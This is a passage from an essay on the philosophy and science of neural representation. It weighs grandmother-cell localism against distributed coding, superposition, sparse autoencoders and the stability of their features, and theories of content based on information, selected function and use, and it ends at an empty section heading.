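Even if the cell represents something, it may not be the person. In the list of cells for Qwen2.5-7B, Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, which is reasonable, but so do Troy and Helen of Troy, and so do the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The researchers recorded at the last token of each name, so these cells may simply respond to "Troy" and "Madrid". That can't fully explain every cell, given the results for "FBI" and for Paris in other scripts. But nobody would label a neuron "Atlético de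 Madrid" if it responded the same way to the city. When the neuron is active, an interpreter has to look at something else to know whether the model is processing the city or the club. By Roy's own test, the neuron on its own can then mean at most something vaguer, perhaps "something to do with Madrid".

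## The view that content belongs to patterns across many neurons

On the distributed view, the Madrid neuron is typical. Contents such as "grandmother" belong to patterns of activity across many neurons, so someone who interprets one neuron at a time will usually miss them.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this view in neural-network research back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described schemes in which each concept corresponds to activity in many units. Hinton separately showed that a network can learn such a scheme, with individual units that encode interpretable features of the concepts. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that everyday concepts correspond to patterns over many units, while a single unit stands for something finer than the concepts we have words for. In these early versions,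 single units have some content, but they don't stand for whole concepts as a grandmother cell is supposed to.

Patterns help a network apply what it learns about one thing to similar things. If the patterns for a spaniel and a terrier share most of their active units, then changing the connections from those units to learn something about spaniels also changes the network's output for terriers. If each breed had its own unit, the change would affect only the output for spaniels. This is a reason to expect networks to use patterns, but it doesn't show that labels for single units are mistaken.

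### Rotating a layer

Take a small network in which connections *W* turn an input *x* into the activities of two units, *h* = *Wx*, and a readout *U* turns those into outputs, *y* = *Uh*. The network is linear, meaning that it only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. Now choose any rotation *R*, replace *W* with *RW*, and replace *U* with *UR*⁻¹. The activities become *Rh*, but the output is

*y*′ = (*UR*⁻¹)(*RWx*) = *UWx* = *y*.

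Suppose a picture of the grandmother produces the activities (1, 0) and a picture of her sister produces (0, 1). The readout takes unit 1 as the score for the grandmother and unit 2 as the score for the sister, which is an ideal case for a localist. A rotation of about 53° turns the grandmother's activities into (0.6, 0.8) and the sister's into (−0.8, 0.6). The adjusted readout computes the grandmother's score as 0.6*h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂, which is still 1 for the grandmother (0.36 + 0.64) and 0 for the sister (−0.48 + 0.48). All the outputs are the same as before, although both units now respond to both women.

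The change need not be a rotation. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, imagine a linear network that encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). An equivalent network could encode "noun" as (0.5, −3, 2) and give the other two similarly irregular codes.

A localist can reply that the original and rotated networks are different objects, so their units may have different contents. Switching off unit 1 in the original network removes the grandmother's score and leaves the sister's unchanged. Switching off unit 1 in the rotated network changes the sister's activities to (0, 0.6), and the readout then gives her a score of 0.48 for "grandmother" and only 0.36 for "sister". The rotation argument therefore leaves open whether the original network has a grandmother unit, but it shows that the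 network's behaviour doesn't require one. If we know only what a linear layer does for the rest of the network, we have no reason to expect its units to correspond to our concepts.

Parts of real language models are like this. The *residual stream* is a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, and nothing in the design singles out individual positions in the list. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), it is meaningless to call these positions neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) adds that earlier researchers found, as expected, that the positions respond to unrelated things.

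Most units in artificial networks also apply a nonlinearity, which makes the units less arbitrary. The simplest common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. It would change nothing in the original network, but in the rotated network it turns the sister's (−0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.6), the same activities as when we switched unit 1 off, and the readout misclassifies her as the grandmother. A new readout might fix this error, but rotating the activities back no longer recovers the original ones, because ReLU has discarded every negative value. We can still reorder the units, or double a unit's activity and halve its outgoing weights, without changing the network's output, but neither change mixes the units.

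ReLU also creates an incentive for training to put different contents in separate units, because two contents that share a unit can interfere with each other at the cut-off. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* notes that contents in such a layer can line up with units but need not. The rotation argument is therefore strongest for the residual stream. It is weaker for units like the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, and for brain cells, which fire only above a threshold and never at a negative rate.

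### Three contents in two units

Units with a nonlinearity are often hard to label too. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a study of the image classifier ResNet50 in which one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines *polysemantic* neurons as those that respond to many unrelated features.

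One explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more contents than it has units. Suppose two units represent three contents, "grandmother", "bicycle" and "rain", along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. When several contents are present, their directions add. To read out a content, we multiply the units' activities, *a*₁ and *a*₂, by the corresponding numbers in its direction and add the results, so the readout for "bicycle" is −0.5*a*₁ + 0.87*a*₂.

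| What is present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Grandmother" readout | "Bicycle" readout | "Rain" readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bicycle | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Grandmother and bicycle | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Grandmother and rain | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Bicycle and rain | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
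| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a threshold turns negative readouts into zero, a content that appears alone has a readout of 1, and the others have 0. When two appear together, each has a readout of 0.5 instead of 1, so a later step that counts a content as present only above 0.75 would miss both. When all three appear, they cancel, and the layer's activity is the same as when none is present.

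No single label fully describes either unit. Unit 2 is positive for a bicycle, negative for rain, and silent both for the grandmother and for a bicycle in the rain. Unit 1 is a better candidate for a label, since it is positive only when the grandmother is present. But the readouts for "bicycle" and "rain" also use its negative values, and we can't tell from a value of −0.5 which of the two is present. If we rotated all three directions by 40°, the label "grandmother" would no longer fit unit 1 even partly.

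Superposition works well when contents are rare. If each of the three is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only 0.03% of inputs, or about 1% of the inputs where any are present. If each is present half the time, two or more coincide on half of all inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small ReLU networks learn such arrangements, with contents laid out as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, and that they switch abruptly between storing a content in superposition and not storing it that way. Some neurons in these networks were polysemantic, and others responded to only one content. According to the paper, it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

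Superposition is different from distribution. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Such a model has more contents than neurons, but no content is spread over several neurons, and an interpreter who knew whether the text was code or fiction could read each neuron alone. This arrangement is much closer to localism than the triangle is.

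Some neurons may only look polysemantic. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, mention an argument by Nick Cammarata that many such neurons detect a single coherent pattern. They infer that polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary. Clock faces and combination locks do share a round dial with marks around the edge, but it is hard to see what the tall birds have in common with them.

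### Replacing units with learned directions

If contents lie along directions, an interpreter can try to find the directions. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller program that researchers train on the activities *h* of one layer. It computes

*z* = σ(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ) and *ĥ* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d.

Here *z* is a list of numbers called *latents*, usually much longer than *h*, and σ keeps them from going below zero. Each latent has a fixed direction, a column of *W*_d, and the full set of directions is called a *dictionary*. The autoencoder approximates *h* by adding these directions together, each scaled by its latent. Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and *ĥ* while keeping most latents at zero. Some versions do this by penalizing active latents, while the popular TopK version keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. An interpreter then looks at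 the inputs that activate a latent and labels the latent.

Solinsky and Pakhomov recount that a team at Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that one latent was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents are generally much easier to label in this way than neurons are.

This method labels directions, which are patterns over neurons, instead of single neurons, so the function *L* now maps directions to contents. That fits the distributed view, but the labelling is still localist, because each latent gets one label that an interpreter can read without looking at the other latents. Whether this is progress depends on whether the directions belong to the network or only to the autoencoder.

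The triangle shows how an autoencoder's latents can differ from the contents a network was built with. Suppose we train a TopK autoencoder on it with only one latent active at a time. With three latents, it can rebuild each content exactly when it appears alone, but not the pairs. With six, it can use the extra three for "grandmother and bicycle", "grandmother and rain" and "bicycle and rain", whose directions lie halfway between those of the contents they combine. It then rebuilds all the contents and pairs exactly. An interpreter would find six clearly labelled latents in a network that we built with three contents.

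### How many features are there?

Researchers have seen something similar in real language models. When they enlarge an autoencoder, one latent often splits into several more specific ones. In an early case, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this process leads towards a final list. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). They compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and two more trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

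They first moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. They compared directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller GPT-2 autoencoder tended to improve its reconstructions, so these latents carried information that it had missed. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, so the smallest was far from complete. Adding latents with a higher similarity tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the same information was counted twice, but the team could use them to replace their counterparts in the smaller autoencoder.

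To test whether latents can be broken into smaller parts, the researchers trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large one. This "meta-autoencoder" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. The researchers then gave a language model the descriptions of such parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. The language model was right in 73% of 1,000 trials, compared with 20% for guessing.

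The parts explain only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so they leave out much of each latent. The result also doesn't settle which level is basic. Describing Einstein as a famous German scientist doesn't mean we think of him by adding up "famous", "German" and "scientist". But the experiment does undermine the hope that larger autoencoders find simpler parts. They seem to do the reverse, because using a single "blue square" latent keeps fewer latents active than using "blue" and "square" together. Choosing the size of the dictionary therefore raises Plaut and McClelland's question about which kinds of toast deserve a unit. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task.

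### Do different training runs agree?

Even two autoencoders of the same size may learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 latents, and they were trained on the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. It did this twice, first comparing the weights that read the activities and then the weights that rebuild them. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

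Only 42% of latents were shared. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents had clear interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its nearest counterpart in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who had only the second dictionary would not have known that the first latent was possible.

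Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on a layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. On average, a latent had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. These numbers can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models differ and Gerasimov's team compared only the weights that rebuild the activities.

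The unstable latents were also active less often, on 0.18% of words or word pieces compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them harmed the language model's predictions much less, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the difference in activity.

The unstable directions from one run lay in much the same region of the space of activities as those from another. To see how this could happen, the team built an artificial data set from 100 known directions, 80 of them scattered through a 32-dimensional space and 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 nearly every time, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. Different runs recovered roughly the same plane but divided it into different directions. This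 is the rotation problem confined to part of the space. The experiment shows that shared planes are enough to produce unstable latents, but not that they produce all of those in GPT-2.

Other autoencoder designs are more stable. When a penalty on active latents replaced the TopK rule, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variance in the activities rather than 89%. The team also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few latents were stable, but automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score well. A description that predicts when a latent is active is therefore weak evidence that the network has the corresponding content.

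Stability is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. All these runs share a training objective, so they can share its distortions. If the demand for few active latents favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", it may do so in every run. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the general moral that a successful autoencoder describes one set of directions without establishing that no other set would do as well. (Interpretations of whole circuits face the same difficulty.)

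### The meaning of combinations

Combinations of latents would matter little if each latent had one content independently of the others. Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when an interpreter reads several latents together. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and use F1 to compare it with the set of inputs on which every latent in a group is active.

In artificial data with one cluster of points among several others, a single latent selected the cluster with an F1 of 0.41, because a simple ReLU latent can only cut the space in two with a flat boundary. Seven latents together reached 0.89, because each excluded different neighbouring clusters. In an image data set, five latents raised F1 for the tench, a fish, from 0.45 to 0.77. For one-star reviews on Yelp, three latents raised it only from 0.54 to 0.59. With TopK autoencoders also included, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best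 score from one latent. But a TopK latent is active only if its activation is among the k largest, so the other latents affect when it fires even though the interpreter doesn't look at them.

The same team examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and asked which latents respond to words that begin with a given letter. The best latent matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The one for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so its content seemed closer to "b near the start". Some pairs of latents had a meaning together that neither had alone. For example, one latent responded to forms of the word "add" and another to verbs for sorting, and both were active for "add", "insert" and "delete". Other pairs fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance, but had no discernible meaning.

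Autoencoders therefore solve part of the problem by finding many directions that are easier to label than neurons and that recur in new runs. But an interpreter still has to choose the dictionary size and decide how to divide some regions of the space, and some contents still belong to patterns, now across latents instead of neurons.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Many researchers hoped for more than this. Paulo and Belrose quote the ambition to list every feature in a model, which might let someone check that the model will never lie. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that this ambition rests on a doubtful assumption, the *strong feature hypothesis*, that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions and that each direction has one meaning people can understand. He accepts that networks represent some contents as directions,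 for which there is plenty of evidence.

One of his objections is that the world doesn't come divided into simple concepts. It isn't clear, for example, whether "dog" or "greyhound" is simpler. A dictionary with a separate entry for every coloured shape might be more exact than one with entries for colours and for shapes, but it would reflect less understanding of how the network works. Another objection is that some internal states may have a job but no content that we could find by looking at inputs. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows the program.

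Smith's most general objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can know how to do something without containing a statement of what it knows. If we explain how someone chooses a chess move by saying that they have a picture of the board in their head, we still have to explain how they choose a move from the picture. Eventually the explanation has to end in processes that simply do the right thing. A network might follow the rule for moving knights through many small habits, none of which represents the rule. Smith also gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero, which may prefer one move to another because it has searched 200 moves ahead. The program represents its choice but may not represent the reason anywhere.

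The AlphaZero example shows that a whole system can have tacit knowledge, but not that a trained network does, because the search is an ordinary program wrapped around the network. The knight example is more relevant, but it describes only a possibility. If Smith is right about tacit knowledge, that is a problem for the distributed view too, because a collection of habits is neither a single active unit nor a pattern of activity.

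One reply to Smith was that we can't yet distinguish a network without such features from one whose features people can't understand. He answered that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the hypothesis would count against it, and pointed to work on features with more than one dimension. Leask and colleagues describe an example from that work, in which a group of latents in GPT-2 represents the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle needs at least two dimensions, and the circle as a whole seems to carry the order of the days. Someone could save the hypothesis by counting the circle as one feature, but each such extension makes it harder to say what would refute it.

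Another reply is that directions should be expected wherever a network makes a yes-or-no decision, because it needs a boundary between the two cases, and the line at right angles to a flat boundary is a direction. This may well explain why researchers find so many directions. It supports the claim Smith already accepts, but not the stronger one, because much of what a network does may not consist of such decisions. Smith has since said that he should have been more confident in calling the strong hypothesis wrong. He still regards autoencoders as useful for exploring a network.

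### Neurons as reasons

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) returns to single neurons but gives up the idea that each should have one label. It treats a neuron as a reason that counts for some propositions and against others, to different degrees. Dark clouds, for example, are a strong reason to expect rain and a weaker reason to expect a cancelled picnic, and we don't have to choose one of these as their meaning.

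To apply the idea, an interpreter chooses a set of inputs and a starting probability for each. A proposition is a subset of the inputs, so "the picture shows the grandmother" is the set of pictures of her. The neuron's activity on input *k* is *x*ₖ. The interpreter multiplies the probability of each input by *e* to the power *x*ₖ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron counts for a proposition *A* is

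½ ln (new odds of *A* / old odds of *A*),

which is positive if *A* has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.

Suppose four pictures are equally likely, and a neuron's activity is 2 for the grandmother, 1 for her sister, 0 for a woman next door and 0 for a teapot.

| Proposition | Old probability | New probability | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
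| Sister | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Grandmother or sister | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A woman | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Teapot | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.65 |

The neuron counts slightly more for "grandmother or sister" than for "grandmother", and we don't have to pick one. It counts slightly *against* "sister", even though it responds to her, because it responds so much more to the grandmother. Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons by adding up the neurons' activities on each input and applying the same formula. Single neurons and patterns therefore get the same kind of interpretation, and a polysemantic neuron is one that counts for several unrelated propositions.

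They tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. For each digit, they found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it, and pushed their activities far in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, this always changed the network's answer. Getting the network to give a particular wrong answer was harder, and similar changes worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. They also used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They reversed 98% of its correct "positive" answers and 99% of its correct "negative" ones by changing ten positions in the residual stream, the five that counted most for the model's answer and the five that counted most against it.

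These changes were large. In the film-review test, the researchers set the five main positions to their average minus five or seven times their current value. As with the Obama cell, the result shows that the positions can control the answer, but not that the model normally relies on them.

The method works on the residual stream, even though the rotation argument implies that the stream's positions are arbitrary, because a reason need not be a natural unit. If we rotate the layer, each new position still has some activity on every input, and the formula still gives a strength for every proposition. We therefore can't use the method to find the right way of dividing up the layer, if there is one. The strengths, like F1, also depend on which inputs we choose. Without the picture of the sister, the neuron's strength for "grandmother" would rise from 0.77 to 1.

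The method also doesn't obviously allow for misrepresentation. If the neuron fires in response to the sister, a localist who has labelled it "grandmother" can say that it misrepresents her. On Hornischer and Leitgeb's account, the firing only provides a misleading reason, just as dark clouds on a day that stays dry are misleading but don't misrepresent the weather.

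## The view that a neuron's content is a fact about its causes, uses or history

A firing can be a mistake only if there is something the unit is supposed to do and fails to do. Neither F1 nor treating neurons as reasons provides such a standard. Many philosophers have looked for one in what causes a unit to fire, how the unit came to be as it is, what later parts of the system do with its activity, or what role the system plays in a community. If a theory of this kind is right, the label "grandmother" is true or false of unit G whether or not interpreters find it useful.

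### Why correlation cannot identify a mistake

On the simplest theory, unit *U* represents *X* if *U*'s activity carries information about *X*. *Mutual information* measures how much less uncertain we are about *U*'s activity once we know whether *X* is present:

*I*(*U*; *X*) = *H*(*U*) − *H*(*U* | *X*),

where *H*(*U*) is the uncertainty beforehand, in bits, and *H*(*U* | *X*) is the average uncertainty afterwards. G fired at 25 of the experimenter's 100 inputs, so *H*(*U*) is 0.81 bits.

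| Label | Mutual information with G's firing |
|---|---|
| Grandmother | 0.31 bits |
| Grandmother or her sister | 0.45 bits |
| Any of the 25 inputs at which G fired | 0.81 bits |

The label "grandmother or her sister" fits G's activity better than "grandmother" does, as it did with F1. The best label lists everything that made G fire, and under that label G is never wrong. So if a unit's content is whatever its activity correlates with best, misrepresentation is impossible.

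The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because a label with an "or" in it can make any error count as correct. In a standard example, a horse detector fires at a cow on a dark night. We want to call this a mistake, but the detector's activity correlates even better with "horse, or cow at night", and the animal is one of those. Requiring that *X* cause the firing doesn't help, because the cow causes it too. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that many points on the path from an animal to a brain cell correlate with the cell's activity, including the pattern of reflected light and the image on the retina.

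Fred Dretske, the philosopher most closely associated with informational theories, used a stricter notion of information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that carrying information is factive for Dretske, meaning that a state can carry the information that the grandmother is present only if she is. When G fires at the sister, it therefore doesn't carry the information that the grandmother is there. Since information in this sense can't be false, Dretske needed something else to explain error.

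Chance correlations are also easier to find in large networks. Landau and Keren discuss the claim that AI models come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow, because they are all approaching the same underlying reality. They report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more chance correlations between their activities and properties of the world. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported similarities between models disappeared. An experimenter who searches a million units for one that tracks the grandmother could likewise find one that correlates with her only by chance.

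### Selected function

Dretske's fuller account, from 1988, adds a job. As Salay (2011), in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, summarises it, unit *U* represents *X* if

1. *U*'s activity varies with the presence of *X*,
2. it does so because *X* causes the activity, or is a necessary part of the cause, and
3. *U*'s role in the system is to carry information about *X*.

The third condition excludes things that meet only the first two. Lightning meets those two because it requires a strong electric field, but it does not have the function of carrying information about electric fields.

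Dretske and Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, derive such jobs from history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. A heart that has stopped still has that function. *Teleosemantics* applies this idea to content. Roughly, unit *U* represents *X* if *U* has its present form because responding to *X* helped earlier systems, or the same system earlier, to succeed.

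This selection can happen through learning. Dretske imagines an animal called Buster that can see dangerous things, Os, and learns to avoid them. Learning connects an internal sign of Os to the movements of running away, which gives the sign the function of indicating Os. If Buster later runs from something harmless that looks like an O, the sign has misrepresented it.

What this theory implies about G depends on how the system learned. Suppose the system is an artificial network whose trainers marked it wrong whenever it called the sister "grandmother". In that case, G was useful because it helped tell the two women apart, and its six firings at the sister are malfunctions. But if the trainers only wanted the network to distinguish family from strangers, firing at the sister was as useful as firing at the grandmother, and G was right all 23 times it fired at either of them.

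If the training pictures never included the sister, the theory does not clearly determine whether G's firing at her is an error. The horse detector has the same problem if none of the animal's ancestors met a cow at night, because nothing then selected against firing at one. We could instead count a firing as an error if further training would remove it, but G's content today would then depend on training that may never happen, and a network that never learns again could make no mistakes.

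A better-known objection is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a perfect copy of a person. The copy behaves just like the original, but neither evolution nor learning shaped it, so on a strict historical theory its brain states represent nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts this conclusion at the moment of Swampman's creation. According to Landau and Keren, he adds that Swampman's states can acquire content once it starts to learn from its successes and failures.

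This makes the result less strange, but it still leaves experimenters unable to establish G's content from its present behaviour alone. They also need to know how the network was trained. If someone filled a network with random numbers that happened to match G's network exactly, every recording and intervention would give the same results in both, although only the trained network would have contents. Experimenters may be able to look up how an artificial network was trained, but for a brain they have to reconstruct evolution and childhood, and it is easy to invent a plausible story about those.

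*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can give a state content only if other parts of the system already use that state in an organised way. Teleosemantics may therefore explain which content a representation has, but not how it became a representation. This is a problem for G only if nothing uses G.

### Can training give one unit a function?

Training adjusts a network's connections to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Training could give G in particular a function even though the loss is a score for the whole network. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, and hearts still have functions, because differences between hearts affected which animals survived.

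In the usual method of training, each connection also gets its own adjustment. After one example, the connection from unit *j* to G changes by

Δ*w*ⱼ = −η *d* *a*ⱼ,

where η is a small step size, *a*ⱼ is the activity of unit *j*, and *d* is the rate at which the loss would rise if G's total input rose slightly. The training program calculates *d* by working backwards from the output through G's outgoing connections. If G has no outgoing connections, *d* is always zero, and the loss never shapes the connections that lead into G. The lamp on Thomas and French's meal machine would therefore get no function from training of this kind, however reliably it tracked the meal.

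If G does have outgoing connections, these adjustments form G's own history. An experimenter who kept records could look up which examples shaped G. She might find that pictures of the grandmother pushed G towards firing and pictures of the sister pushed it towards silence. This would be good evidence that training made G a means of telling the two women apart, and that its remaining responses to the sister are failures.

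However, *d* also depends on what the other units do. Suppose another unit, H, fires only at the sister and cancels G's effect on the output. The network never confuses the two women, so reducing the loss does not require G to stop firing at the sister. G and H together have the function of recognising the grandmother, and G on its own is better described as responding to either woman. A network could contain many units like G and still make no mistakes, as long as its units corrected for each other.

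The rotation argument is a problem for this view too. If we rotate a linear layer before training and then use the formula above, the network goes through rotated versions of the same steps, with the same loss at each one. Its history then gives no more reason to assign functions to units than to any other set of directions. This symmetry fails if the layer has a nonlinearity, or if the training method scales each connection's step separately, as many popular methods do.

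In his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), Shea used a theory of this general kind to assign contents to clusters of activity patterns across a whole layer, rather than to single nodes. On his account, a cluster's content depends on inputs, outputs and the circumstances in which the cluster developed. The idea that function fixes content is therefore compatible with assigning content either to single units or to patterns across many units. Training can give a single unit a function, but we would have to look at G's training, and at units like H, to know whether G has one.

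### Use by later stages

Another way to give G a role is to look at how the system now uses its activity. On this theory, unit *U* represents *X* if later parts of the system use *U*'s activity as information about *X*. In *What are representations for?* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao distinguishes this idea, that a state carries information for a user, from the practice of identifying patterns of activity by what they vary with. She associates the first with philosophers and psychologists and the second with neuroscientists.

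Jacqueline Harding has turned the idea into criteria for language models. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paraphrase (*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025), a pattern of activity represents a property if it meets three conditions.

- *Information*: the pattern correlates with the property well enough that a *probe*, a small program trained on the activities, can detect the property.
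- *Use*: removing this information makes the model worse at its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: copying the activities from an input that has the property into the processing of one that lacks it makes the model more likely to treat the second input as if it had the property.

To apply a use theory to G, we need to know where its outgoing connections lead. Firing at the sister is a mistake if G drives an announcement that grandmother has arrived, but correct if G unlocks the front door for members of the family. If G does both, whether the firing is a mistake depends on which use we consider. A use theorist can accept this, but then G has no single label.

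*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises a related objection, that Harding's criteria depend on a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less useful for explanation. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers that criterion redundant, at least for beliefs. Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. This seems right for G. If the system greets the sister as grandmother, we want to explain the greeting by saying that some state in it represented her as the grandmother. We can't do that if we interpret G as representing the list of 25 inputs, because on that interpretation G is never wrong.

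Another version of the theory is based on prediction. The horse detector is mistaken about the cow if its firing makes the animal expect the wrong things, for example that a torch would reveal a horse. If the animal instead expects a brown coat or black and white patches with equal confidence, "horse, or cow at night" describes the detector well. Of G's 23 firings at the two women, 17 (74%) were at the grandmother. Later stages are therefore not mistaken if they respond to G by treating the grandmother as about three times as likely as her sister, but they are mistaken if they treat her as certain. An experimenter could test this without knowing anything about G's training. But G makes no predictions by itself, so the error belongs to G together with whatever uses it.

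The main weakness of use theories is that whatever uses a neuron's signal may use it wrongly. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), including Cao, discuss people who put on prism glasses and then reach to one side of an object, although their visual system still has good information about where it is. They suggest calling this *misuse*. Misuse is hard to identify if G's content depends on what later stages do with G, because any response that seems wrong could instead be taken to show that G has a different content.

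### Ramsey's challenge

William Ramsey, another philosopher, thinks that detectors such as G don't represent anything. He complains that researchers often skip the question of whether detectors represent anything and ask only whether the brain encodes things in grandmother cells or in distributed patterns. Salay agrees, and gives Bowers's definition of localist coding as an example.

Ramsey objects to Dretske's third condition, which requires Dretske to show that evolution or learning recruited a state *because* it carried information. Ramsey thinks a state carries information only in the sense that an observer could infer something else from it. If we drip water on salt, an observer could infer from the dissolving salt that liquid is present, but the salt dissolves whether or not anybody makes the inference.

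Ramsey applies this to one of Dretske's examples. Some bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnetic particles, which point towards magnetic north and so towards deeper water with less oxygen. The particles influence which way the bacteria swim, and Dretske thinks they represent the direction of oxygen-free water. Ramsey replies that they are only a causal link between the conditions and the swimming, since nothing in the bacterium uses them to find anything out. G might likewise be just a causal link between a face and a spoken name.

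One answer is that even a very simple detector can represent something if its output goes to a system that can act in different ways, depending on its other states. The bacterium does roughly one thing with its particles. The Obama cell in Qwen2.5-7B is more promising, because when Yona and colleagues activated an entity's cell, the model could answer different questions about that entity. G would qualify as representing something if the system used its activity to unlock the door in the afternoon, make a phone call at night, and answer when someone asked who was in the photograph. This answer leaves open how flexible the receiving system has to be, but it does identify a real difference between G and the salt.

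Another answer is that maps represent, even if detectors do not. Artiga (2026) calls this view *structuralism* and traces it to Ramsey's later work. It holds that some representations are distinctive because a system exploits a correspondence between their structure and the structure of what they represent. A single unit with one activity value has little structure to exploit. The circle of weekdays in GPT-2 is a better candidate, because its order matches the order of the days.

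But if Ramsey's argument works against detectors, it probably works against maps as well. A map inside a machine also affects behaviour through its physical properties, and nothing in the machine need look at it to find anything out. It seems more likely that the argument asks for too much. We can grant that only physical causes move the bacterium and still say that the information explains why its movements tend to succeed. (The philosopher Frances Egan goes further than Ramsey in one respect, and argues that contents about the outside world are no part of a computational theory proper.)

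Salay concludes that neurons can't be detectors. She compares being a detector to being a worker ant, which requires a colony. Both depend on a role in a larger system, and she thinks that descriptions of neurons as pieces of hardware can't include such a role. The comparison seems to help her opponents more, because we can still point to an individual ant in a colony that is a worker. In the same way, G may be a detector only because of the system around it, but G would still be the detector.

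### Environment and community

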